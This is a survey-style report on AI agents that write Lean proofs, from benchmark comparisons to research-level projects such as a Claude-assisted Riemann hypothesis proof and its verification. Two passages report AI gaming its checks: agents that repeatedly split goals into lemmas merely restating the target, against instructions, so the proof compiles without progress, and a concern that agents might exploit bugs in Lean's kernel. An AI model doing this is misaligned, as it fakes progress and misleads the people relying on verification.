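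An agent also has to remember the feedback it gets. In Requena and colleagues' tests, replacing full transcripts with short notes raised the number of proved theorems by 7% on average, cut the total cost by 20% and halved the variation between runs. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a memory of past failures cut the work on one graduate algebra problem from 30 rounds to 7 and the cost from $17.26 to $4.56. On an olympiad problem, the agent recorded that it kept hitting the same recursion error, changed its approach and finished in round 9, while the version without memory was still stuck after 31 rounds. These are single examples that the developers picked, so they show how memory can help but not how much it helps on average.

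### What splitting a proof into lemmas adds

LEAP first tries to prove a goal directly. If that fails, it writes a sketch that splits the goal into lemmas, as other agents do, and records the goals and sketches in a graph. A goal can have several alternative sketches, and it is proved when every lemma in at least one of them is proved.

These are the numbers of problems that different setups solved on Lean-IMO-Bench, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

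| Setup | Basic (of 30) | Advanced (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 independent proofs | 6 | 1 |
| One proof with up to 20 revisions | 11 | not reported |
| Lemmas, but not shared between branches | 22 | 12 |
| Lemmas shared across the whole proof (LEAP) | 25 | 17 |

The last two rows are a fair test of letting LEAP reuse a lemma anywhere in the proof. Reuse means LEAP doesn't have to prove the same fact again in another branch, and it helped more on the Advanced problems. The jump from 11 to 22 is bigger but harder to interpret, because a system that splits a goal into lemmas makes many more model calls than one that revises a single proof, and LEAP could attempt each problem twice. Some of that gain may come from a larger compute budget.

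Splitting proofs into subgoals doesn't guarantee a good result by itself. Hilbert also does this, and it solved 11 Basic and 2 Advanced problems in these tests using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2. LEAP's developers point out that Hilbert may waste effort by repeatedly revisiting related subgoals.

A lack of mathematical ideas was apparently not the main obstacle for single-shot attempts. When Gemini received a correct informal proof and only had to translate it into Lean, it still solved only 6 Basic problems and 1 Advanced problem. Numina-Lean-Agent, by contrast, gained a lot from its informal prover, possibly because an informal proof helps much only if the model can also repair its Lean code.

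Erdős problem 125 shows how splitting a lemma into smaller claims can help. The problem asks whether the numbers formed by adding a sum of distinct powers of 3 to a sum of distinct powers of 4 have positive lower density, meaning that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to every sufficiently large bound. In one run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, the agent guessed that the answer was no and sent four open goals to AlphaProof, which proved three supporting bounds in ten minutes but failed on the main lemma. The agent then replaced the unproved part of that lemma with two smaller claims, that some powers of 3 and 4 lie close together and that the sums leave a gap at those scales. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

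The kernel accepts useless splits as well as useful ones. When Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at the best failed attempts on a sample of unsolved problems, they often found the whole difficulty contained in one `sorry`, in a lemma that restated the target in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. On Putnam problem A5, a version of LEAP unfolded the definitions in a goal and then folded them back, producing a lemma identical to the original goal. Such a sketch compiles, and the agent can repeat this step until its budget runs out.

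LEAP uses a language model to review each proposed split and reject those that don't make the problem easier. LEAP solved A5 within two runs with this reviewer, but eight runs without it failed. The comparison covers only one problem, which the developers chose because it was among the hardest.

### How much depends on the language model

Feedback and lemmas help only if the model can use them, and some models can't. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their plain loop with two smaller models, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 100 times on each of the nine Erdős problems with a 24-hour limit. Neither model solved any of the problems. Adding AlphaProof to the loop with Gemini 3.0 Flash didn't help either.

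LEAP's tests make it possible to change the model and the harness separately, because its developers also ran Numina-Lean-Agent with two different sets of models. On the 30 Basic problems, the systems solved:

| Harness | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, with Gemini 3.1 Pro for discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 13 | 23 |
| LEAP | 25 | 27 |

Changing the harness adds 12 problems with Gemini and 4 with Claude. Changing the model adds 10 problems in Numina-Lean-Agent and 2 in LEAP. The share of progress that came from better models therefore depends on which harness you start from, so a single percentage makes little sense. A strong model and a strict harness each make up for the lack of the other.

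The table has weaknesses. Each team developed its harness around the model it mainly used, and adapting Numina-Lean-Agent to Gemini may have hurt its performance. The figure of 27 comes from a single brief evaluation. Six of the 30 problems are geometry, where almost every system fails. LEAP with Gemini had already solved the other 24, so a better model could improve on its score only by solving geometry problems.

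Single-shot tests can also hide differences between models. In Requena and colleagues' experiments, the Claude and Gemini models scored about the same on their own, but inside the agent the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems. The Gemini models kept importing files that didn't exist or parts of older Lean and Mathlib versions. Bad imports caused 56% of the errors for Gemini 3 Flash and 33% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with about 1% or less for the two Claude models. The agent spent its attempts fixing these imports instead of working on the proof.

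More reasoning per attempt can replace some iterations. When Requena and colleagues raised Opus 4.5's reasoning limit from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens, it improved as much as it did with twice as many iterations, at a much lower cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at 10,000 tokens. A developer who varies only the number of iterations could easily miss the gain from more reasoning.

### Trained provers and what their scores cost

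PutnamBench is the best place to compare agents with specially trained provers, since most teams have reported scores on it. Requena and colleagues collected the figures for the trained systems from earlier papers, and the last row adds Lwin's agent from the previous section:

| System | Solved | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.1% | 1,024 attempts |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 13.0% | 184 attempts |
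| Requena and colleagues' agent, with Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.7% | one run of up to 50 iterations |
| Hilbert | 55.9% | one run |
| Hilbert | 70.0% | 1,840 attempts |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | 10 days on an Nvidia H20 chip |
| Lwin's agent, with Claude Opus 5 | 100% | a median of 7 compilations |

Provers that only write whole proofs are far behind all the others. Training and agency can be combined, however. Seed-Prover 1.5, which learned to call tools during training, solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems from 2025, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). It also beat Requena and colleagues' agent on two sets of harder algebra problems, by 80% to 66% on the graduate-level set and 33% to 24% on the most difficult one.

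The minimal agent came close to Hilbert's single-run score with about a hundred times fewer tokens, and it cost an average of $12.60 per problem across all its benchmarks, including failures. The comparison calls for caution because Requena and colleagues give Hilbert's single-run score as 55.9% in their results but 45.9% in their survey of earlier work. They also let their agent search the web, where solutions to many old Putnam problems are easy to find. They argue that writing valid Lean is the hard part, and the translation test in LEAP supports this, but the comparison with provers that lack web access is still unequal.

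Lwin's result means that PutnamBench can no longer separate the strongest systems. It's unclear how much of the rise from 54.7% to 100% comes from the better Claude model. Both agents are fairly simple loops, but their harnesses differ, and nobody has published results for the same loop with both models on the full benchmark.

None of these comparisons gives both sides the same amount of money. Tsoukalas and colleagues come closest, since they plot the solve rate against dollars spent, which lets readers compare versions at the same cost. In their curves, a tenth prover adds much less than a second. Requena and colleagues compare equal numbers of proofs, although a proof written with feedback and notes uses more input text than one written without them. LEAP's tests equalize neither money nor the number of proofs, and its developers warn that token counts from different systems are not comparable.

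Reports of solved research problems are usually even harder to interpret. *FrontierMath Erdős* quotes a 2026 lecture in which Tao said that most such evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". He complained that people announce successes but not failures, that they often don't disclose the cost, and that it's unclear how much mathematicians helped. DeepMind's study reports all 353 attempts, but gives no total cost for the 344 failures.

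Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents a new benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, selected them. Every system has to prove or disprove each problem within the same fixed budget. Epoch AI supplies a standard agent that can delegate to subagents, keep notes and check how much time and how many tokens it has left. The agent has no internet access, and comparator checks its proofs in a separate container. This setup should allow a fair comparison of language models, but it won't show which harness is best because the harness stays fixed.

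### What isolated theorems leave out

In all these experiments, the agent gets a finished statement, the definitions it depends on and a working version of Mathlib, so much of the work that makes a repository difficult is already done. In AlphaProof Nexus, the agent can't import another file. Its successes are concentrated in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where, as Tsoukalas and colleagues point out, Mathlib is mature and problems often split into manageable pieces. A project in a less developed area would have to build its own definitions first, and none of these benchmarks gives credit for choosing good ones.

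LEAP solved up to five more problems in a set of 30 by sharing lemmas within a proof, but scoring each theorem separately fails to measure whether a lemma would also help in later files. Benchmarks scored this way will tend to favour agents that find the quickest proof of each theorem, even if the intermediate results can't be reused.

The plain loop in AlphaProof Nexus works partly because its provers don't need to coordinate. They all try to prove the same statement, and when one succeeds, the harness can discard the others' work. In a large formalization, agents have to build on each other's definitions and lemmas, and discarding nine attempts out of ten at every step would soon become expensive. The finding that simple loops are good enough for single theorems may therefore not carry over to large formalizations.

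For the largest proof they describe, LEAP's developers gave the system about 20 pages of informal argument for part of a problem by Donald Knuth, on splitting a certain network into three closed routes that each visit every point. LEAP broke the argument into a graph of lemmas and produced more than 5,000 lines of Lean. The developers did not run the version without shared lemmas, or a plain loop, on the same task, so we cannot tell whether the proof needed LEAP's extra structure.

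## Research-level proofs and the human share of the work

Since 2025, agents have also worked from research papers and open problems, which is closer to what mathematicians want from them than solving benchmarks. Each project is a single success rather than an experiment, mostly described by the people or company behind it, so as evidence it is roughly like a case report in medicine.

A case report can establish that something happened. If the Lean code is public, anyone can compile it, so the publisher's commercial interests don't matter. But failures usually go unreported, as Tao complained, so case reports don't show how often the same approach fails. They also rarely give the hours people put in.

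The table lists seven projects, ordered roughly from most to least human input. The order is partly a judgement call, because there is no common scale for comparing a blueprint with a mathematical idea.

| Project | Reported | Lean code | Time | People supplied | Agents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | Feb 2026 | 20,000 lines, then 60,000 | 5 days, after nearly 2 years of human work | blueprint, definitions and the first 20,000 lines | the remaining proofs |
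| Brascamp–Lieb inequalities | 2026 | over 8,000 lines | under 2 weeks, intermittently | the preprint, hints and blueprint edits | much of the code, about 70 new definitions and lemmas |
| Strong prime number theorem | Sep 2025 | 25,000 lines | a few weeks | "scaffolding" and review of key lemmas | most statements and proofs |
| Riemann hypothesis | Nov 2026 | 17 million lines | about 6 weeks | the starting idea and direction | much of the later argument |
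| Riemann hypothesis, short version | Nov 2026 | 76,000 lines | a few days | direction and advice | all the code |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Feb 2026 | about 200,000 lines including dimension 8 | 2 weeks | the published paper | the formalization |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Aug 2026 | not stated | two sessions, the second of 1.5 days | a request, encouragement and later review | the idea, the proof and the paper |

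### Formalizing known proofs

The prime number theorem approximates the number of primes up to x as x / ln x when x is large, and its strong form adds a bound on the error. Volunteers had been formalizing the theorem for some time. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who designed the project's blueprint, describes software engineers who would each take on one goal in a few free hours at the weekend, so the project advanced slowly but steadily.

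In September 2025, an agent called Gauss finished the strong form in a few weeks. Its developer, Math, Inc., reports about 25,000 lines and 1,100 theorems and definitions, including the complex analysis that the proof needs. The company says that Gauss produced most of the statements and proofs, with "targeted human scaffolding" and human review of key lemmas and strategies. That scaffolding could be anything from occasional hints to a detailed plan of the whole proof, so it is hard to say how independent Gauss was. It would also be unfair to compare its speed with that of volunteers who worked in their spare time.

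Sphere packing, the problem of arranging equal balls as densely as possible without overlap, is a better-documented case. In 2016, Maryna Viazovska proved that the best arrangement in eight dimensions is the E8 lattice, whose balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. In March 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize the proof. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes how it ended.

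The proof uses a theorem by Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Take a smooth, rapidly decaying function f on d-dimensional space that is not zero everywhere. Suppose f is never positive at distance 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform f̂ is never negative. Then no packing can have a density greater than

f(0) / f̂(0) × (volume of a ball of radius 1/2).

Viazovska's breakthrough was to construct a function for which this bound is exactly the density of E8, so no packing can beat it.

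By early 2026 the human team had written about 20,000 lines of Lean that defined packings and density, stated the main theorem, and developed much of the theory of modular forms that Viazovska's function depends on. One of the biggest gaps was a proof that the Fourier transform leaves one part of this function unchanged and flips the sign of the other. On paper, the proof moves the path of an integral through the complex plane. Mathlib's theorems covered such a move only for rectangular paths, and the path here was a wedge that touches the real line, where the team had not defined the functions being integrated.

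In five days, Gauss proved this step and everything else that was missing, working from the team's blueprint and code. According to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing*, the team had estimated that the remaining work would take six months with existing tools. The project grew from 20,000 to 80,000 lines, and a later cleanup cut it to 60,000.

The five days cover only the last stage of the work. Math, Inc. had been collaborating with the team since November 2025, and an earlier version of Gauss had already proved several facts for the project. Hariharan and colleagues also stress that Gauss used the human-written definitions and proof plan directly. The case is therefore evidence that an agent can finish a well-prepared project quickly, not that it could have done the preparation.

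Mathematicians disagreed about whether this was a good way to finish. Hariharan and colleagues, one of whom works at Math, Inc., report both skepticism and optimism about the company's role, and attribute the skepticism to conflicting aims. They quote Jeremy Avigad, who pointed out that nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The participants had wanted to understand her argument better and build libraries that other projects could use, whereas Gauss took the shortest route to a complete proof and produced highly repetitive code. The team has since been cleaning up that code and checking whether Gauss followed the intended argument, and it may replace some of the proofs. The five-day figure doesn't include this human work.

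Math, Inc. says that Gauss formalized the dimension-24 proof in two weeks, starting from the original paper alone and looking up other literature as needed. This is stronger evidence of independence than the dimension-8 project, though Gauss probably had some help from that earlier work. Viazovska and four colleagues had solved dimension 24 within days of her dimension-8 result, using similar methods, so much of the dimension-8 formalization should have been reusable.

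Accounts of the sphere-packing formalization's size differ. Math, Inc. counts about 200,000 lines for dimensions 8 and 24 together, while EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* gives over 200,000 for dimension 24 alone. Line counts also aren't a good measure of how much mathematics a project contains. Math, Inc. points out that the largest human projects with a single goal rarely exceed 500,000 lines and can take a decade or longer, but its own project reached 500,000 lines before Gauss, its AI agent, refactored it to 200,000.

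In the Brascamp–Lieb project, as in dimension 8, the author of the original proof was on the team. When a formal statement turned out to be false, the mathematician who wrote the preprint could say what it should have been, a kind of human input that is easy to overlook.

All of these projects, like the eleven-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, also began with an argument that mathematicians had already accepted. For a new result, a person or an AI has to find the argument first.

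### A new bound from a non-mathematician's request

The Riemann zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis says that all its zeros, apart from the "trivial" ones at the negative even numbers, have real part 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line in the complex plane. Over several decades, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the bound to 67.2%.

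Claude combined recent work by several number theorists with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. It studied a space of functions with a quadratic form, which works like a large symmetric matrix, and in which zeros on the line produce positive directions and zeros off the line produce negative ones. To bound the number of zeros on the line, one can therefore bound the number of positive directions. The simplest inequality of this type says that if a matrix has eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on with a positive sum, then at least

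(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

of them are positive. Claude used an inequality of this kind, which needs only the two sums and no information about individual zeros. It could compute the sums with known methods.

The human part of the search was small. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros, reviewed each other's arguments, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. They also downloaded 54 papers to check that the result was new. The two sessions produced 31 million output tokens. During this time Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which Anthropic thinks helped Claude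 get over its initial skepticism about making progress.

This is the least human direction of any project in the table, although Sumner's decision not to accept the first failure was important. People did more after the search ended. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude on a Lean proof, which passes comparator. According to Anthropic, Lean had no part in finding the idea, and the agents tested their work with numerical experiments and reviews by other agents.

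Anthropic also published detailed transcripts, so outsiders can see what the human typed. It did not say how many other open problems its staff had given to Claude without success.

A success rate is equally hard to work out for OpenAI's best-known result, the Navier–Stokes proof announced on 8 September 2026. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the 10,000 agents and that the proof has passed a formal check in Lean. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by the Hindustan Times, says that OpenAI had started a week earlier by running a powerful model on a number of problems, using millions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI's success on Navier–Stokes therefore came from one of several attempts, and its cost should include the others.

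Long runs on open problems don't need thousands of agents. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* describes how a system with two parts, Rethlas and Archon, worked for 80 hours on Anderson's conjecture, a problem in algebra.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the Riemann proof

In August, Anthropic said it didn't expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* went further, saying the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a four-page announcement and about 17 million lines of Lean that prove the hypothesis.

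*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes much of the announcement, which is the main source on who did what. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simpler "toy" setting, and that he steered Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

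He gives one example. Mathematicians long ago proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs a function that vanishes many times over at each point of interest. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this repeated vanishing, because they can't be differentiated. Alpöge and Claude imitated it with theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function, called an automorphic form, into another. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes up to X, a length that Alpöge found astonishing.

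According to thezvi, Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and ends on 16 November. OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that day, a weaker statement that mathematicians regard as a step toward the full hypothesis. Alpöge's proof took about six weeks, but he had prepared for much longer. The Hindustan Times says he had been obsessed with the problem since childhood and had learned the tools he might need to attack it. The proof also seems to have drawn on OpenAI's work, so Claude and one mathematician were probably not the only contributors.

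*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the Lean code, explains the argument in three stages:

1. The first stage bounds weighted sums over the primes. A zero with real part β makes these sums fluctuate by about x^β, so a zero to the right of the line would cause fluctuations much larger than √x. The proof finds positive combinations of the sums that stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε is any small positive number, throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2) for arbitrarily large Y.
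2. The second stage shows that such a bound is incompatible with any zero to the right of the line. It uses the Mellin transform, an integral that turns each zero into a point where another function becomes infinite.
3. The third stage uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs every nontrivial zero of real part β with one of real part 1 − β. If there are no zeros to the right of the line, there can be none to the left.

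Nearly all the difficulty is in the first stage, which uses deep results about automorphic forms and Galois representations. The code reflects this. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, a Chinese news report, describes a volunteer analysis in which the final argument accounts for only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools it needs, including established theories that were missing from Mathlib. Most of what Claude wrote was therefore a very large formalization of existing mathematics, which the new argument builds on.

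It is unclear how much of this Claude did independently. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits he has only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, especially higher-rank automorphic forms, so he can't have directed those parts in detail. But the Hindustan Times concludes that Claude "wasn't working autonomously", because Alpöge knew the problem well enough to point it in the right direction. Alpöge has not disclosed his prompts or the amount of computing he used, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude worked for days between his messages or answered him every few minutes.

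### What the checks established

The community verified the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, declares "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The first reason it gives is that the formal statement is right. Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.

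Mathlib defines the Riemann hypothesis as the statement that every complex zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, unless the zero is a negative even number or 1. The zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics, but a Lean function needs a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

Second, dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles. Third, it proves this exact statement. The community wrote a separate file containing only the Mathlib statement, and two independent tools, one of them comparator, matched it against Alpöge's theorem. Finally, several independent proof checkers accepted the proof. Lean source files can run programs while they compile, so malicious code in the original could in principle have interfered with a check. The checkers avoided this risk by working from an exported copy that contains only data.

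Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that by the evening of the announcement he had compiled all 175,187 modules and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official versions byte for byte, which rules out an altered Mathlib. Nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

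When Sutherland posted those results, comparator and Lean's own kernel were still checking the exported proof. Older versions of two checkers could not process it because they did not support one of its definitions. Another checker hit its default step limit in five modules and passed them once he raised the limit. None of these outcomes was a rejection of the proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, but the verdicts come from the checkers, and he published the files, logs and commands needed to repeat them.

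One of the checkers was con-leche, a new program that Breitner wrote after AI models found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug rather than do a hard proof, although Breitner says he has never seen one try unless asked to. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. It processed the whole Riemann proof in just over three minutes on 64 threads.

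The communities' certificate covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's library also proves four other theorems, including the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study primes in arithmetic progressions. Con-leche confirmed that all five theorems match a separate file of statements.

Even for a formal proof of this size, the kernel's check let readers accept the result without trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. This mattered because Alpöge released the proof the day after Anthropic's stock market listing, when the company had an obvious interest in good news. The kernel does not check his account of how he and Claude worked.

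### Where the proof stands

Alpöge joked in his announcement that Claude's attempt to write the proof in ordinary prose ran to 250,000 pages of "slop". Many people took this seriously, and the Hindustan Times quoted him without questioning the figure. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he admitted on 23 November that he had been joking about the written version, and that he apologized. The Lean proof was unaffected.

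He also acknowledged that the code contains a lot of unnecessary material. Volunteers had tried to shorten it by deleting everything the final theorem doesn't use. ITHome reports that this removed at most about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had much more success by rewriting the proof with Claude. On 25 November they released a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original's length. In a reply quoted by ITHome, Sernau gave only a rough description of the method. The team expanded the definitions to get one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and then packed it into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the compact version in an hour or two, while the original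 took 21 hours on a powerful cloud server.

Techno-Science reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version on 26 November, and that the software found no errors. According to the project's documentation, Claude wrote all the code, people gave direction and advice, and no mathematician had read the proof all the way through.

People are now trying to understand the proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a Czech report on the situation at the start of December, describes an outline by Rubinstein that explains the central argument in 15 steps. One of its main ideas is to construct mathematical objects that are divisible by high powers yet can't be very large. Two book-length reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, are also available. AI wrote much of both, and nobody had completed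 an independent human review of either. According to the report, there was no known substantive error in the original proof.

Axiom Math announced on 29 November that it had extended the original proof's method to the zeta functions of certain number fields. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiles and relies on three declared extra axioms, each standing in for a theorem from the literature. Someone still has to compare these axioms with the published theorems, so the extension is less secure than the original proof, which uses only Lean's standard axioms.

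The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". In the same article, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands the proof.

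Some of his colleagues were harsher. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects their comments to other publications. Andrew Granville thought that Alpöge should have prepared a readable account before announcing anything, and Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Both object to the kind of work that Alpöge left for others, much as the skeptics did with sphere packing, and neither, as quoted, disputes that the theorem is true.

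It remains unclear how much credit belongs to the person. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the mathematics blogger Persiflage (2026) considers Alpöge perhaps the best in the world at getting new theorems out of AI, but doesn't know how much of that comes from skill and how much from access to better models and more computing power. He suspects both contribute.

A small piece of evidence about computing needs comes from an outside developer quoted by ITHome, who was also shortening the Riemann proof and claimed to have covered about 70% of it in 35,000 lines. The developer used a single agent running GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 ChatGPT plan, and avoided subagents because they used up the weekly allowance too quickly. If the claim is right, shortening an existing proof may not need many agents. Only Alpöge and Anthropic know how many agents it took to find the proof in the first place.

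## Teams of agents that formalize whole textbooks

A textbook contains hundreds of statements and often has no single main theorem, which lets many agents work on it at once. It also contains the definitions and standard results that research papers take for granted, many of which Mathlib still lacks. Josef Urban showed that one coding agent could formalize the first chapters of a topology textbook. Several teams have since tried to get many agents to share one code base in order to cover whole books in weeks.

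### How RepoProver divides the work

Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, used a system called RepoProver to formalize Darij Grinberg's graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, which has more than 500 pages (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). They first tried a simpler design, in which one agent wrote all the statements, launched a prover for each theorem and merged the results. It could handle a short paper or a book chapter, but the supervising agent's context was too small for anything longer.

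So the group copied how human programmers work on large projects. RepoProver keeps all the code in git, a program that records every change. Each agent edits its own copy of the code, called a branch, and opens a pull request to ask for its changes to be added to the main branch, which is the official version. The agents communicate only through files in the repository.

A sketcher agent starts each chapter by writing Lean versions of all the definitions and theorem statements, with a `sorry` in place of each proof. A prover agent then takes a theorem and tries to prove it. If the statement looks wrong, the prover can correct it or report the problem. Two reviewers read each pull request. One compares the statements with the book, and the other checks naming, documentation and code structure. The change enters the main branch only if both approve, it doesn't conflict with other changes, and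 the repository still builds. Otherwise the agent gets the comments and tries again, up to ten times, unless a reviewer rejects the change outright.

Some jobs don't belong to any one theorem, such as replacing a placeholder definition with the real one and repairing the proofs that used it. RepoProver tracks these in an issue tracker, a folder of short text files that describe open problems, and each maintainer agent takes one issue. A prover agent edits a single Lean file, while a maintainer can edit many. The largest change by a maintainer covered 14 files.

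The table shows how the work was distributed. A turn is one call to the language model.

| Role | Job | Runs | Average turns per run | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketcher | write a chapter's statements | 85 | 60 | under 0.1% |
| Prover | prove one theorem | 8,704 | 50 | 30% |
| Maintainer | resolve one issue | 6,467 | 126 | 54% |
| Mathematical reviewer | compare statements with the book | 6,797 | 22 | 5% |
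| Engineering reviewer | check code quality | 6,805 | 13 | 2% |
| Triage, scan and progress | update the issue list and track targets | 1,188 | 132 | 10% |

The token logs for the first hours are incomplete, so the sketchers' share was probably higher than recorded. Nearly half of the runs were reviews, but they used few tokens. Maintainers used more than half of the tokens, though some of those went to filling leftover gaps in proofs. Even so, keeping a large project consistent seems to take at least as many tokens as proving its theorems one by one.

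After a week, the repository had about 130,000 lines of Lean and 5,900 declarations. It included all 340 definitions and theorems that a language model had picked from the book as targets. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 without internet access.

The system made about 30,000 agent runs, averaging 55 turns each, and no single agent worked on the book for the whole week. Only about 3,500 runs changed the main branch, and most of these changes were around 100 lines long. The project's memory was stored in the repository, so a new agent could continue from where an earlier one had stopped.

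### What the textbook cost

The runs read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million. At full price this would cost about $430,000, almost all of it for reading, because a model rereads its whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds m tokens, a run of T turns reads

m + 2m + … + Tm = m × T(T + 1) / 2

tokens. For 55 turns, that is 1,540m. Model providers reduce this cost by caching, which means storing text the model has already read. At the prices Gloeckle and colleagues assumed, a new token costs three times the normal price once, including storage, and a tenth of the normal price each time the model rereads it. A run of 55 turns then costs as much as 319m tokens at the normal price, a saving of almost 80%. For the whole project, this gives about $86,000 for reading and $14,000 for writing, or $100,000 in total. That is roughly $200 per page.

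The $100,000 figure is a rough estimate, because the logs didn't record how often caching worked and the formula treats all runs as equally long. Gloeckle and colleagues say it is no more than the salaries of a team of human experts doing the same job, but they don't show a calculation. The claim is plausible, since $100,000 pays one specialist for perhaps a year, and few people could formalize 500 pages of graduate mathematics in that time. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of the researchers who built RepoProver and watched it run.

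Gloeckle and colleagues expect the cost of formalizing a textbook to fall by a factor of three to ten without better models. About half of what the agents read was in runs that the system dropped when the researchers restarted it, mostly because of early technical problems. The savings would also come partly from a graph of task dependencies. RepoProver had no such graph, so it kept launching agents on tasks that depended on unfinished work.

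### Four ways that agents get in each other's way

Many of the same researchers built a second system, AutoformBot, which does use a dependency graph. An orchestrator agent reads the book and turns it into a graph of tasks, and worker agents take each task once everything it depends on is finished. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) name four problems that appear when thousands of agents share a repository: incompatible designs, duplicate work, tangential goals and failures that spread through the queue for merging changes. They don't assign one remedy to each problem, so the matches below are an interpretation of their design. The examples come from RepoProver.

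Two of Grinberg's proofs use the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for rearranging numbers in a grid. Different agents defined it separately for each proof, and the two definitions were incompatible and both wrong. Provers proved the lemmas that held anyway. For the others, they filed issues and counterexamples, but none fixed the cause. In AutoformBot, the definition would be one task, and the theorems that use it would wait until it had passed review. This prevents competing versions, but it makes a mistake in the accepted version more serious.

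*Duplicate work.* RepoProver's agents defined the same basic object, the N-partition, three times in different chapters. When the system detected this, an agent wrote a shared fourth version. Two files eventually switched to it, but 8,000 lines depended on the third version, so the agents kept that version and proved it equivalent to the shared one. AutoformBot's task tracker records which statements are pending, in progress or finished, so that agents don't take on the same job. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, reports that in early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, agents also duplicated work until the Prove2Me platform gave them a shared dependency graph.

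AutoformBot sometimes gives one task to several workers and cancels the rest once one of them passes every check. On a small test book, runs with three or five workers per task finished 62–68% of the targets in four hours, compared with 44% for runs with one worker per task. At small token budgets, they also finished more targets for the same number of tokens, possibly because finishing the easy early tasks quickly made more of the graph available.

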